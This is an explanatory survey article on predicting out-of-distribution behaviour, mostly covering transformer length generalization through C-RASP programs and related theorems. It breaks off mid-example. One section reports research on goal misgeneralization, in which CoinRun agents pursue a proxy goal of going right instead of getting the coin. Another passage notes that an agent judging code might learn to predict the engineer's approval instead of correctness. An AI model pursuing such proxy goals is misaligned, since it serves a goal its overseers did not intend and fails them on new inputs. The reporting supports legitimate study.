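# Can structured representations make out-of-distribution behaviour predictable in advance?

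## What would it mean to predict behaviour outside the training data in advance?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that engineers specify only in part. They choose its general form, which contains many adjustable numbers called parameters, and a training procedure then changes those numbers until the program's outputs fit a large set of examples. In reinforcement learning, which deals with games, robots and other tasks involving a series of actions, the examples are the program's own attempts at the task, and training makes it more likely to repeat choices that led to reward, a numerical score. Such a program is called an agent, and the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes is called its policy.

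Training examples come from a source, such as a hospital's archive of scans, a game's level generator, or a script that prints random strings. The training distribution is the range of inputs this source produces and how often it produces each. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the source would never, or almost never, produce it. Models are usually tested on fresh examples from the same source, and even if a model passes perfectly, we may still not know how it will behave on OOD inputs. One way to find out is to run it on some. Predicting its behaviour in advance means stating what it will do on such inputs without having observed it on them.

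Structure is one possible basis for a forecast. A structured representation, such as a program, a graph, or a set of objects and their relations, expresses inputs or rules in explicit parts and operations. A structural prior, fixed before training, restricts the form of the rule that a model can learn or favours some forms over others.

### Why the examples leave the rule open

There are eight three-letter strings that contain only a and b. Suppose engineers want a model that answers yes when a string has more a's than b's, but the script that generates their training strings happens to produce only six of the eight.

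| String | More a's than b's? | First letter is a? | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `aaa` | yes | yes | yes |
| `aab` | yes | yes | yes |
| `aba` | yes | yes | yes |
| `bab` | no | no | yes |
| `bba` | no | no | yes |
| `bbb` | no | no | yes |
| `abb` | no | yes | no |
| `baa` | yes | no | no |

Both rules give the right answer on all six training strings but disagree on `abb` and `baa`. Two more rules fit equally well: answer yes when either condition holds, or only when both do. Together, the four rules cover every possible pair of answers to `abb` and `baa`, and repeating the same six strings would not narrow the choice. The number of possible labellings grows quickly with string length. The two original rules disagree on ten of the 32 five-letter strings, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to label those ten while labelling the other 22 correctly.

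Suppose a structural prior lets the model use only the number of a's and the number of b's, not their order. The model then treats `abb` as the same input as `bab`, whose training label is no, and `baa` as the same input as `aba`, whose label is yes. Anyone who knows about this restriction can predict both answers before training starts, assuming only that the model will fit its six examples. A model that can use only the first letter is just as easy to predict, but it will answer yes to `abb`, which is wrong.

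Generalizing predictably and generalizing well are therefore separate properties. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the difference with six imaginary self-driving systems. All six score 62.5 per cent overall on roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. Bends account for most of one system's failures, so a passenger with a map can tell which trips to avoid. For two of the others, any pattern in the failures is hard to find. Real networks may sometimes fail predictably too. According to *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), their outputs often drift towards a fixed value as inputs move further from the training data, and this value is often close to the best single answer the network could give without using the input.

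The strings above are a contrived example, but trained networks can also agree on familiar data and differ on new data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models) to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either nested properly, like `(()())`, or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so counting the brackets and checking the nesting gave the same labels. All the models reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings from the same source. They were then tested on strings such as `))((`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but don't nest properly. Some models' answers followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a small group's answers depended only on the first bracket. Which rule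 a model followed depended most on its number of layers and a training setting called weight decay, but also on the seed, which fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the training data.

The first-bracket group does not fit this picture well. Its shortcut mislabels half of the negative training strings, so these models cannot have been relying on it for familiar inputs by the end of training. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is a mechanism left over from early in training, which later learning suppressed only on familiar inputs. If so, a list of simple rules that fit the training data can leave out the rule that a model will follow on unfamiliar inputs.

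D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on fresh data from the training source. They found this problem in production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. Changing only the random seed could produce models that scored equally well on ordinary tests but behaved differently on tests designed to probe them. Underspecification makes failures harder to predict than a flaw in the data does, because two runs of the same training process can fail differently. An example of a data flaw is a skin-lesion classifier they cite, which relied heavily on the surgical ink around spots that doctors had judged cancerous. Any model that fits such data well will probably do the same, so one could predict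 that failure.

### CoinRun and the wrong goal

When the model is an agent, the rules that fit the training data can give it different goals. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and a coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles between them. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and the coin is the only source of reward.

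In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents received only the pixels of the screen and learned to play well. For the test, the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles and headed for the right-hand end, but they generally ignored the coin. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical reward in every training level, just as the two string rules gave identical labels. "Go right" is a proxy goal, which earns about the same reward as the intended goal in training but a different reward elsewhere.

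Two experiments suggest that the agents largely ignored the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the original experiment on 50,000 levels with the coin moved, and their agent picked it up in 59.13 per cent of them. A blind program that only moves and jumps to the right gets the coin in 55.50 per cent, because a character crossing a level runs into many coins by accident. The small difference plausibly reflects the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible, and the agent's average reward hardly changed.

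The training levels fit both "go right" and "go to the wall", so Langosco and colleagues tested which the agent had learned by building levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on to the right every time. Yet the critic, a second part of the same system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest values just short of the wall, so one training process had produced two different proxies. It was also fairly easy to change what the agent learned, since placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved its behaviour.

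Their definition of goal misgeneralization has two conditions. The policy's reward in the new environment is low, and its behaviour there nevertheless looks goal-directed. To make the second condition exact, they compare two explanations of the path the policy takes:

P(path | agent) = Σ P(path | R) · P(R), summed over possible reward functions R

P(path | device) = Σ P(path | d) · P(d), summed over possible fixed response rules d

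Under the agent explanation, the policy pursues some reward function, and each candidate function is weighted by its prior plausibility. Under the device explanation, the policy maps observations to actions without pursuing a goal. A policy with low reward misgeneralizes its goal if its paths are more probable, on average, under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. In a check on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid, a path that led straight to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent's. A path that wandered mostly at random after the starting point changed had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in one like CoinRun, researchers have to judge by watching the agent and using controls like the invisible coin.

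An agent that loses competence behaves differently from one that competently pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. The agent got stuck when its view was flipped upside down, but when its partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed as skilfully as before and kept collecting penalties. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is capable of the intended task in the new environment, at least after a little further tuning. Otherwise, they treat it as a capability failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes the two cases by also scoring policies on the proxy goal, which isn't used in training. Low reward on the intended goal and a high score on the proxy suggest that the policy has learned the wrong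 goal rather than lost competence.

The distinction affects how to respond to a failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned model of reward. Improving the world model should make the agent more competent. But if the reward model is biased, this could make its behaviour worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

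### What one can forecast, and when

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of goal misgeneralization "does not predict in advance" which of the possible goals an agent will learn.

Forecasts differ in how much they claim. A modest forecast covers only whether performance will hold, such as whether a network trained on strings of up to 32 symbols will still be correct at 256 (called length generalization). A forecast of the rule the model has learned is more informative because it also covers what the model will do when it goes wrong. For example, it could predict that an agent will run to the right-hand end once the coin moves, rather than only that it will score badly. The most demanding kind of forecast is a guarantee, a proof that covers every input of some class, however long. Such proofs usually need assumptions about the learned rule or how training selects it, and real training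 may not satisfy them.

The information available to a forecaster also depends on whether the forecast is made before or after training. Before training, the forecaster has the task, the architecture and the training plan. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, derived forecasts from this information using seven mathematical theories of transformers, each of which classifies a task as easy or hard. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, pose the corresponding problem for goals, which is to predict which objects an agent will seek out in an unfamiliar maze given only the sequence of tasks in its training. After training, the forecaster can also inspect the learned rule, if it has a readable form, or the network's internal activity on familiar inputs, which is what Li and colleagues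 used. A forecast made after training can therefore take account of how a particular run turned out, which an earlier forecast has to treat as chance.

Testing on OOD samples differs from both. D'Amour and colleagues recommend such "stress tests", and they seem hard to do without, but the results cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. Watching the model on familiar inputs may not show how it will behave on unfamiliar ones. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, from labels that are always right. It may learn to predict correctness, or to predict what the human engineer would say. Both policies are optimal in training, but they give different answers on code written to fool the engineer.

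### How to score a forecast

The CoinRun result may seem predictable in hindsight, but a forecast would have had to specify whether the agent would go right or go to the wall. A forecast counts only if someone wrote it down beforehand, along with the measure of success. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) propose doing this in two steps, once before training and once before the final test. They use a study of social media posts to show how a researcher who picks the measure afterwards can report whichever result suits. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be right almost 100 per cent of the time, since few posts do. When the task is to predict the number of re-posts, the predictions account for only about 35 per cent of the variation.

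The forecast should also beat a constant guess. In the length-generalization experiments of Altabaa and colleagues, transformers failed on ten of sixteen tasks, so always predicting failure would have been right ten times. Four of the seven theories were each right eight times. The blind program in CoinRun provides the same kind of baseline for claims about an agent's goal.

Finally, one training run is not enough to test a prediction. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of random seeds, with examples up to length 35, and tested them at length 40. At many model sizes, runs with the same data and settings fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer sums and one that did not. A single success confirms very little in such cases, so it makes more sense to forecast the share of runs that succeed.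 It also matters what a published score counts. Altabaa and colleagues trained each task with three model sizes, nine ways of encoding position and five seeds, and counted it as solved if any one of those 135 models passed. That is a fair test of what the architecture can learn, but it can overstate how likely a single trained model is to succeed.

A measure may predict well only for a narrow class of models. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) offers one that does not depend on the trained model. The measure's rank correlation with actual length generalization was 0.90 for transformers with one layer and one attention head (the component that gathers information from other positions in the input), but 0.31 for those with two layers and four heads.

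### Where the structure can sit

Structured representations can be used in several places. A policy can be a program, written in a general-purpose or task-specific language, so that a person can read it before running it. A neural network can have modules that match the steps of a known algorithm. An agent can receive its surroundings as a set of objects and relations instead of pixels. Researchers can look for readable mechanisms inside an ordinary network after training, or explicitly list the goals that fit its training data. The description of the task can also be structured, for example by checking whether a short C-RASP program solves it. C-RASP is a small counting-based language whose programs transformers can carry out.

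## Does writing a task as a simple program show whether a transformer will handle longer inputs?

C-RASP programs work by counting, and transformers can count because of attention, which moves information between positions in the input. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position. At first this vector encodes the symbol at that position and, in many models, a positional encoding, which marks the position's place in the input. Successive layers then update the vectors. In each layer, attention mixes in information from other positions, and then a small neural network processes each vector separately.

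Transformers that produce text from left to right let each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. For position i, an attention head computes a score for every position j up to i, by multiplying a "query" vector from i with a "key" vector from j. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ exp(score(i, k)), summed over all k ≤ i

The head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values", and adds the result to the vector at i. It in effect copies from a single position if one score is far above the rest, and takes a plain average if all the scores are equal. Suppose the value is 1 wherever the symbol is a and 0 elsewhere. After `abb`, the plain average is 1/3, the share of a's so far, and a second head can compute the share of b's, 2/3. Both shares have the same denominator, so comparing them also compares the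 counts. The same two heads would work on a string of three thousand symbols.

### The RASP-L conjecture

In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav turned these operations into a programming language called RASP. A transformer could carry out many RASP programs in principle but would struggle to learn them. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, therefore restricted RASP to a smaller version called RASP-L. Each line of a RASP-L program either changes every position separately or performs an attention-like step. RASP-L has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program may compare two positions or step from one to its neighbour, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

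"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?" conjectures that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at all lengths, the solution must be a short program in RASP-L, and the training data must be diverse enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs. The third condition matters even for easy tasks. A model trained to count from one number to another on sequences of up to 50 symbols was almost perfect at 100 symbols, but models trained on sequences of a single length didn't generalize at all.

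Zhou and colleagues found short programs for four tasks: counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol, and copying a string with no repeated symbols. Transformers could do all four on inputs longer than those they were trained on. The researchers found no short program for addition, for copying strings with repeats, or for parity, which means deciding whether the number of 1s is even. On addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance once the test inputs were five or more symbols longer than the training inputs.

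Changing the format of a task gives more persuasive evidence. When a model writes out the running parity after each 1, with markers to help it keep its place, each step has a short program. Most runs trained this way on inputs longer than about 35 handled length 50 perfectly. But writing out intermediate steps doesn't help in itself, since generalization got worse on finding the most frequent symbol when the added steps looked natural to a person but had no short program.

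Zhou and colleagues called their conjecture "phenomenological", meaning that it describes a regularity in what transformers do without explaining the weights they learn. The conjecture is also less useful for forecasting because RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so when nobody can find a program for a task, it is hard to prove that none exists.

### Two C-RASP programs, line by line

C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, has an exact definition. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), it has become the standard formalism for studying what left-to-right transformers can do. A C-RASP program is a fixed list of lines. Each line computes a truth value or a whole number at every position i, and may use the lines above it.

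| Operation | How it is written | Result at position i |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol test | Q_a(i) | true if the symbol at i is a |
| Logic | not P(i); P(i) and R(i) | a truth value |
| Counting | #[j ≤ i] P(j) | the number of positions up to i where P is true |
| Arithmetic | C(i) + D(i); C(i) − D(i); 1 | a whole number |
| Choice | P(i) ? C(i) : D(i) | C(i) if P(i) is true, otherwise D(i) |
| Comparison | C(i) ≤ D(i) | true or false |

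The program accepts a string if its last line is true at the last position. A larger version of the language adds position tests, which can be periodic, such as whether position i is even, or local, such as which symbol comes just before i. Transformers without positional encodings correspond to the plain version, and those with a learned encoding for each position correspond to the larger one.

A program for majority (more a's than b's) takes three lines. The last three columns show its results on `abb`, one symbol at a time.

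| Line | Meaning | a | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A(i) := #[j ≤ i] Q_a(j) | a's so far | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B(i) := #[j ≤ i] Q_b(j) | b's so far | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| M(i) := not (A(i) ≤ B(i)) | more a's than b's | yes | no | no |

The last entry is no, so the program rejects `abb`.

Balanced brackets need more work, because equal numbers of opening and closing brackets are not enough. The program below accepts brackets that nest properly to a depth of at most four. It follows a program for balanced brackets by Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, with an extra line to limit the depth. The example string is `())(`. ("Or" and "=" are shorthand for combinations of the basic operations, and 4 is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.)

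| Line | Meaning | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O(i) := #[j ≤ i] Q_((j) | opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C(i) := #[j ≤ i] Q_)(j) | closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| E(i) := not (C(i) ≤ O(i)) | a bracket has closed that never opened | no | no | yes | no |
| T(i) := not (O(i) − C(i) ≤ 4) | more than four are open | no | no | no | no |
| V(i) := E(i) or T(i) | there is a violation here | no | no | yes | no |
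| N(i) := #[j ≤ i] V(j) | violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D(i) := N(i) = 0 and O(i) = C(i) | balanced, with no violations | no | yes | no | no |

At the fourth position the counts of opening and closing brackets are equal again, so a program that compared only O and C would accept the string. But N is still 1, because a count of past violations never goes back to zero. This is how a C-RASP program keeps a record of an earlier event. In a transformer, one attention layer does the first round of counting and the next counts violations. Without the line for T, the program accepts balanced brackets of any depth.

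### From conjecture to theorem

Huang and colleagues proved that a C-RASP program for a task guarantees length generalization, but their proof applies to an idealized training procedure, not to ordinary training. At stage n, the procedure considers transformers that accept inputs of up to n symbols. It discards those that get any input of length n/2 or less wrong, then selects one whose complexity score is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The score adds up the number of layers and heads, the number of bits per parameter, the sizes of the weight matrices, and a penalty for attention between distant symbols that is based only on their positions.

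If a C-RASP program solves the task, then after some stage N₀, every transformer the procedure selects is correct on all inputs up to its full length n, even though it was fitted only on inputs up to half that length. The guarantee also holds for any other schedule in which the training length keeps growing, even if the test length grows much faster.

The proof depends on there being only finitely many candidates. A C-RASP program translates into transformers whose layers, heads and precision stay within fixed limits at every input length, so a correct solution of limited complexity is always available and the procedure never needs to select a much more complex one. Only finitely many distinct algorithms fit within any such limit. Each wrong one makes a mistake on some string, and the procedure discards it for good once the training inputs are long enough to include that string, so beyond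 some training length only correct algorithms are left.

The argument depends on the limit on precision. Suppose the correct rule accepts strings with at least as many 1s as 0s. A rule that accepts strings when 1.001 times the number of 1s is at least the number of 0s gives the same answers on every string shorter than 2,001 symbols. If parameters could be any real number, then for any finite set of examples, some incorrect rule would be close enough to the correct one to fit them all. The penalty on distant attention similarly rules out accidental links between positions. Two positions 80 symbols apart never occur together in training inputs of length 50, so without the penalty a transformer could fit those inputs and still have a strong, accidental link between the two positions. Ordinary training has no such penalty, but Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights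 tend to keep these links small in wide networks. They also assume that the transformer's internal algorithm is the same wherever in its context window the input begins.

Two further assumptions are less realistic. The first is that the procedure has the correct answer for every input up to the training length. Real training uses only a sample of these inputs. With a two-letter alphabet, there are 2^50, or about a quadrillion, strings of 50 symbols. The second is that the procedure finds a solution close to the simplest possible. Real training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps and may settle on a different solution. Huang and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. They also give no value for N₀, the point at which the guarantee begins, though later work has put bounds on the training length required.

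The theorem assumes complete data, which avoids the problem Li and colleagues found with brackets, where some transformers learned to count and others to check the nesting. Both rules have C-RASP programs, so nobody could have predicted from the existence of a program which rule a given model would follow. If the training data had included every short string, `)(` would have distinguished the rules, because it passes the count but fails the nesting check. The theorem therefore addresses whether a transformer will extend a task to longer inputs when its data fully specify the task at short lengths. It doesn't help predict which rule a transformer will learn when several fit the data.

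### What follows if there is no program

The theorem doesn't imply that transformers fail whenever a task has no C-RASP program. The equivalence that Huang and colleagues prove is with "limit transformers", mathematical objects that each describe a single algorithm for all lengths. Every C-RASP program corresponds to a limit transformer, but it is not known whether every limit transformer has a matching program. If a task has no limit transformer, the idealized procedure must fail for some choice of training and test lengths, though it might still succeed on inputs up to twice the training length.

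Copying arbitrary strings is a task of this kind. Suppose we cut an input of 2N symbols in half. In a limit transformer, attention can sort the positions in the first half into only a fixed number of groups, so the second half receives little more than a count and a total for each group. These take a number of bits proportional to log N, while an arbitrary string of N symbols takes about N bits to describe. If the string is long enough, the second half can't receive all the information needed to copy it. Addition fails too, since adding zero to a number means copying it.

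This argument doesn't rule out parity, where a single bit about the first half would be enough. The proof that parity has no C-RASP program works differently. Take strings made only of a's, and suppose that a program has to say whether their number is even. As the string grows, its answer must alternate between no and yes for ever. But in a program without position tests, every true-or-false line eventually settles on one value:

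1. The test for a is true at every position.
2. If a line has settled, a count of the positions where it is true either grows by one at each step or stays the same. Sums and differences of such counts change by a constant amount at each step, so on a graph they are straight lines.
3. Two different straight lines cross at most once. A comparison between them therefore gives the same result at every position after the crossing.
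4. Any later line that counts the results of this comparison is again counting something that has settled.

The program has a fixed number of lines, so beyond some length its answer never changes.

Position tests solve this special case, because a string of a's has an even number of them exactly when its last position is even. They don't solve parity in general, where b's can appear anywhere. Suppose each a sits at the same place in a long block of b's, and all the blocks have the same length, which is a multiple of every period in the program's position tests. Every a then falls at the same point in the cycle, and local tests around it cover only b's. The position tests give the same results in every block, so the program behaves like one without them, and its answer must eventually stop changing as blocks are added.

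Nobody has proved that parity also lacks a limit transformer, so the forecast that transformers will fail on it depends partly on experiments rather than on the theorem alone. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. Their main test used 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize. Transformers generalized on all thirteen languages that have a program in the larger version of C-RASP and failed on the other four. One of those four is the flip-flop language, in which a and b set a switch, e leaves it alone, and the string is accepted if the last setting was b. The transformers succeeded at checking brackets nested twelve deep, which a person would find harder than the flip-flop language.

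Predicting success every time would have been right on 13 of the 17 tasks. Predicting success only for the star-free languages, an older class that excludes any task involving remainders, such as telling odd from even, would have done equally well. The same rule applied to AC⁰, the class of problems that shallow circuits of simple logic gates can compute, would have been right on 15. But on eight further tasks, including sorting and addition, AC⁰ gives the right prediction for only three, while C-RASP does so for all eight. These results are impressive, but they were not pure forecasts, because most of the tasks came from earlier studies and the behaviour of transformers on some of them was already known. Huang and colleagues also chose training settings that performed well up to length 100.

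### A procedure that decides for every regular language

Finding a C-RASP program takes ingenuity, and proving that none exists can require a separate argument for each task. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, August 2026) replaces this work for all regular languages with an algorithm that determines whether a program exists in C-RASP without position tests.

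The algorithm's input is the language's syntactic monoid. Two strings are equivalent if swapping one for the other inside a longer string never changes whether the longer string is in the language. Parity has two classes of equivalent strings, those with an even number of a's and those with an odd number. The monoid is the table that gives the class of the string formed by joining a string from one class to a string from another or the same class. For example, joining two odd strings gives an even one. The table is finite for every regular language.

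The algorithm tries to reproduce this table with a stack of counters. Each counter assigns whole numbers to the classes so that joining strings adds their numbers, and it can use the values of earlier counters. If the counters distinguish all the classes, the language has a C-RASP program. Yang and colleagues prove that if some classes remain undistinguished and no further counter would help, no such program exists. The number of steps grows polynomially with the size of the monoid, but a machine with ten states can have a monoid with ten billion elements.

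The result also shows that a regular language is in C-RASP exactly when it can be built from layers of balanced-bracket languages, each with a limited depth. The depth-four example above is one of these basic components.

Languages that look almost the same can differ in whether a transformer handles longer inputs, which makes the answer hard to guess. (ab+bbaa)* contains all strings made by joining copies of `ab` and `bbaa` in any order, and (ab+aabb)* does the same with `ab` and `aabb`. Only the first can be written as a C-RASP program, and it was also the only one that transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols extended to longer strings.

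The reason is clearer if we track the number of a's minus the number of b's. In the first language, each `bbaa` takes this difference from 0 to −1, −2, −1 and back to 0. At −1, the next symbol must be b on the way down and a on the way up, so a program has to distinguish the two cases. It can do this by counting visits to −1 and −2, including the current one. Every trip below zero passes through −1 twice and −2 once, so the number of visits to −1 is one more than twice the number of visits to −2 on the way down, and exactly twice that number on the way up.

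In the second language, the difference reaches 1 after the first letter of either block and again after `aab`. After the first letter, the next symbol can be a or b, but after `aab` it has to be b. The difference can now rise above zero and return in two ways, so counting its visits to 1 no longer tells these situations apart. The language contains a flip-flop. From either situation, reading `ba` leads to the one after a first letter and reading `baab` leads to the one after `aab`, so the outcome depends on which string came last. A local position test would solve the problem, because a program could then reject any a that follows a b and brings the difference up to 2. The predicted failure is therefore specific to transformers without positional encodings.

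To test the classification more widely, Yang and colleagues trained small transformers of this type on 125 regular languages, 100 of them randomly generated. The models had to track the state of each language's corresponding machine after every symbol. They were trained on 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols, with a fifth held back for validation, and tested on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed close to perfect well beyond the training lengths on languages in C-RASP, but usually fell sharply soon after length 50 on the others.

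C-RASP also fits the results better than two rival classes, one narrower and one wider. The narrower class, the R-trivial languages, consists of those whose machine never returns to a state after leaving it. Going by Yang and colleagues' table of languages, predicting success only for this class would have been wrong for roughly a quarter of the 125 languages, all of them in C-RASP and all handled by transformers at longer lengths. The wider class also allows some counting of remainders, and predicting success for all of its members would have been wrong for about a fifth of the languages.

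These results come from favourable training settings. For each language, Yang and colleagues tried many model sizes and learning rates and kept the combination that did best on the longest test strings, provided that it was perfect at the training lengths. They then trained with up to 1,000 random seeds until they had five perfect runs, and reported the best one. This selection makes the successes less convincing but the failures more so, since even the best combination failed on longer strings for languages outside C-RASP. The gap between languages inside and outside C-RASP still remained when Yang and colleagues averaged over the five seeds, when they used ten times as much training data, and when they tested 50 more complicated languages with training strings of up to 200 symbols.

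Researchers disagree about whether transformers can handle longer strings from languages that lie in C-RASP but outside the R-trivial class. Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell suggested in 2025 that they consistently fail. Yang and colleagues point out that this study included only three such languages. It also trained models to classify whole strings as correct or incorrect, while the models Yang and colleagues trained had to track the state at each step. If that difference explains the conflict, a forecast needs to specify the form of the training task as well as the language.

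### When the number of objects grows too

C-RASP assumes a fixed alphabet, but longer problems often involve new objects as well as more steps. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) extended it to such cases with C*-RASP, which adds an operation for checking whether the same object name appears near two positions, whatever the name is. They studied plan verification, where a model is given a starting situation, a list of actions and a goal, and must decide whether every action is possible and the plan achieves the goal. If every action changes each fact it is supposed to change, counting is enough. For example, a ball is in a bag if the number of times it has been put in, plus one if it started there, exceeds the number of times it has been taken out. If actions can be redundant, such as putting in a ball that is already there, the model has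 to find the last relevant action, which is the flip-flop problem again. Sarrof and colleagues trained transformers on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. In a domain with coloured balls and bags, accuracy stayed high when redundant actions were forbidden and fell with length when they were allowed. The team also used Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off. The models did no better than chance when the effect of a press depended on the current state of the lights, because the task then contained parity, but they generalized perfectly when each combination of states had its own named action, although the puzzle and the number of lights were the same. This kind of forecast therefore applies to a particular encoding of a problem, and a different encoding can reverse it.

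## How long must the training examples be to guarantee correct behaviour at every length?

Huang and colleagues proved that their idealized procedure gets any task with a C-RASP program right at every length once the training strings are long enough, but they did not establish how long that is. A forecaster needs to know, because the theorem could support a real guarantee if the required length were 30 symbols but not if it were 30 billion.

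### Length complexity

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) defines the required length as the "length complexity". For a given way of writing rules down and a limit c on their size, this is the smallest length n such that any two different rules of size at most c disagree on at least one string of n symbols or fewer. It is always finite, because there are only finitely many rules of size at most c and any two different ones disagree on some string.

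Finite automata make a good small example. These machines move between a fixed number of states as they read a string, and accept it if they end in an accepting state. Suppose we know that an automaton has two states and reads only a's and b's. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in the slides for *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, show that its answers on the seven shortest strings are enough to identify it:

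| String | (empty) | `a` | `b` | `aa` | `ab` | `ba` | `bb` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | accept | accept | reject | accept | reject | reject | accept |

The automaton accepts the empty string, so it starts in an accepting state. It rejects `b`, so reading `b` takes it to the other state, which must be rejecting. It accepts `a`, so reading `a` leaves it in the starting state. Only the two moves out of the rejecting state are still unknown, which leaves four possible automata. It rejects `ba`, so reading `a` keeps it in the rejecting state, and it accepts `bb`, so reading `b` takes it back to the starting state. The automaton therefore accepts exactly the strings with an even number of `b`s, and we can predict its answer on a string of a million symbols.

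This works only because we knew there were two states. A three-state automaton that rejects only the strings with exactly one b gives the same seven answers but accepts `bbb`. For automata with up to c states, Chen and colleagues prove that strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough.

The same reasoning applies to other kinds of rule. If the training data include every string up to the length complexity, only one rule of size at most c fits them, and a learner that picks the simplest rule consistent with the data will find it. If the strings stop short of that length, there are two different rules of size at most c that fit the same data, and any learner will get one of them wrong.

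### Bounds for one layer, and for some programs with two

The simplest C-RASP programs that Chen and colleagues study have one layer of counting. They read strings of 0s and 1s and accept when

a · (number of 1s) − b · (length) − d > 0

where a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T, and a is positive. Majority, for example, has a = 2, b = 1 and d = 0. To identify such a program, it is enough to have strings up to a length proportional to T². Chen and colleagues sketch the proof for d = 0, when the program accepts if the share of 1s is above b/a. Two different fractions with denominators of at most T are at least 1/T² apart, so some string of T² symbols has a share of 1s that is above one threshold but not the other. With T = 100, that means 10,000 symbols.

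In the first layer of their two-layer programs, K heads each check at every position whether the share of 1s so far is above some fraction. The second layer counts how often each check succeeded, multiplies each count by a whole-number weight, and compares the total with a multiple of the string's length. For these programs, the sufficient length is T raised to a power proportional to K. However, the programs cannot add a constant to a comparison, so they have no equivalent of the line that limited open brackets to four in the earlier example. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that such programs cannot recognize brackets of limited depth at all.

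### Why two-layer programs have no general bound

According to Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, once two-layer programs can use constants, no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length for every program size c, even though the length complexity still exists for each c.

To see why, suppose someone had such a formula. A computer could then decide whether any two C-RASP programs are equivalent, meaning that they accept exactly the same strings. It would compute the length for the larger program and check whether the two programs differ on any string up to that length. Conversely, a computer that could decide equivalence could list all programs up to size c, pick out the pairs that are not equivalent, and try longer and longer strings on each pair until the two programs disagreed. The greatest length it needed would be the length complexity. A computable bound therefore exists exactly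 when equivalence is decidable, which Chen and colleagues had proved for rules in general.

An algorithm for deciding whether two programs are equivalent could also decide whether a program accepts any string, by comparing it with a program whose last line is always false. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues turn equations into programs to prove that this simpler question is undecidable.

A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation whose solutions have to be whole numbers, such as x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ = w⁴. With some extra variables, one can break any such equation into steps of the form x = c, x + y = z or x · y = z. A string then represents the value of each variable by the number of times its letter occurs. Checking x + y = z takes one comparison of counts. C-RASP cannot multiply two counts, so for x · y = z the string has to lay the product out in blocks. This string represents 3 × 2 = 6 (the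 spaces are only for readability, and Y and Z are extra letters):

`xxx zzzy ZZZY zzzy ZZZY`

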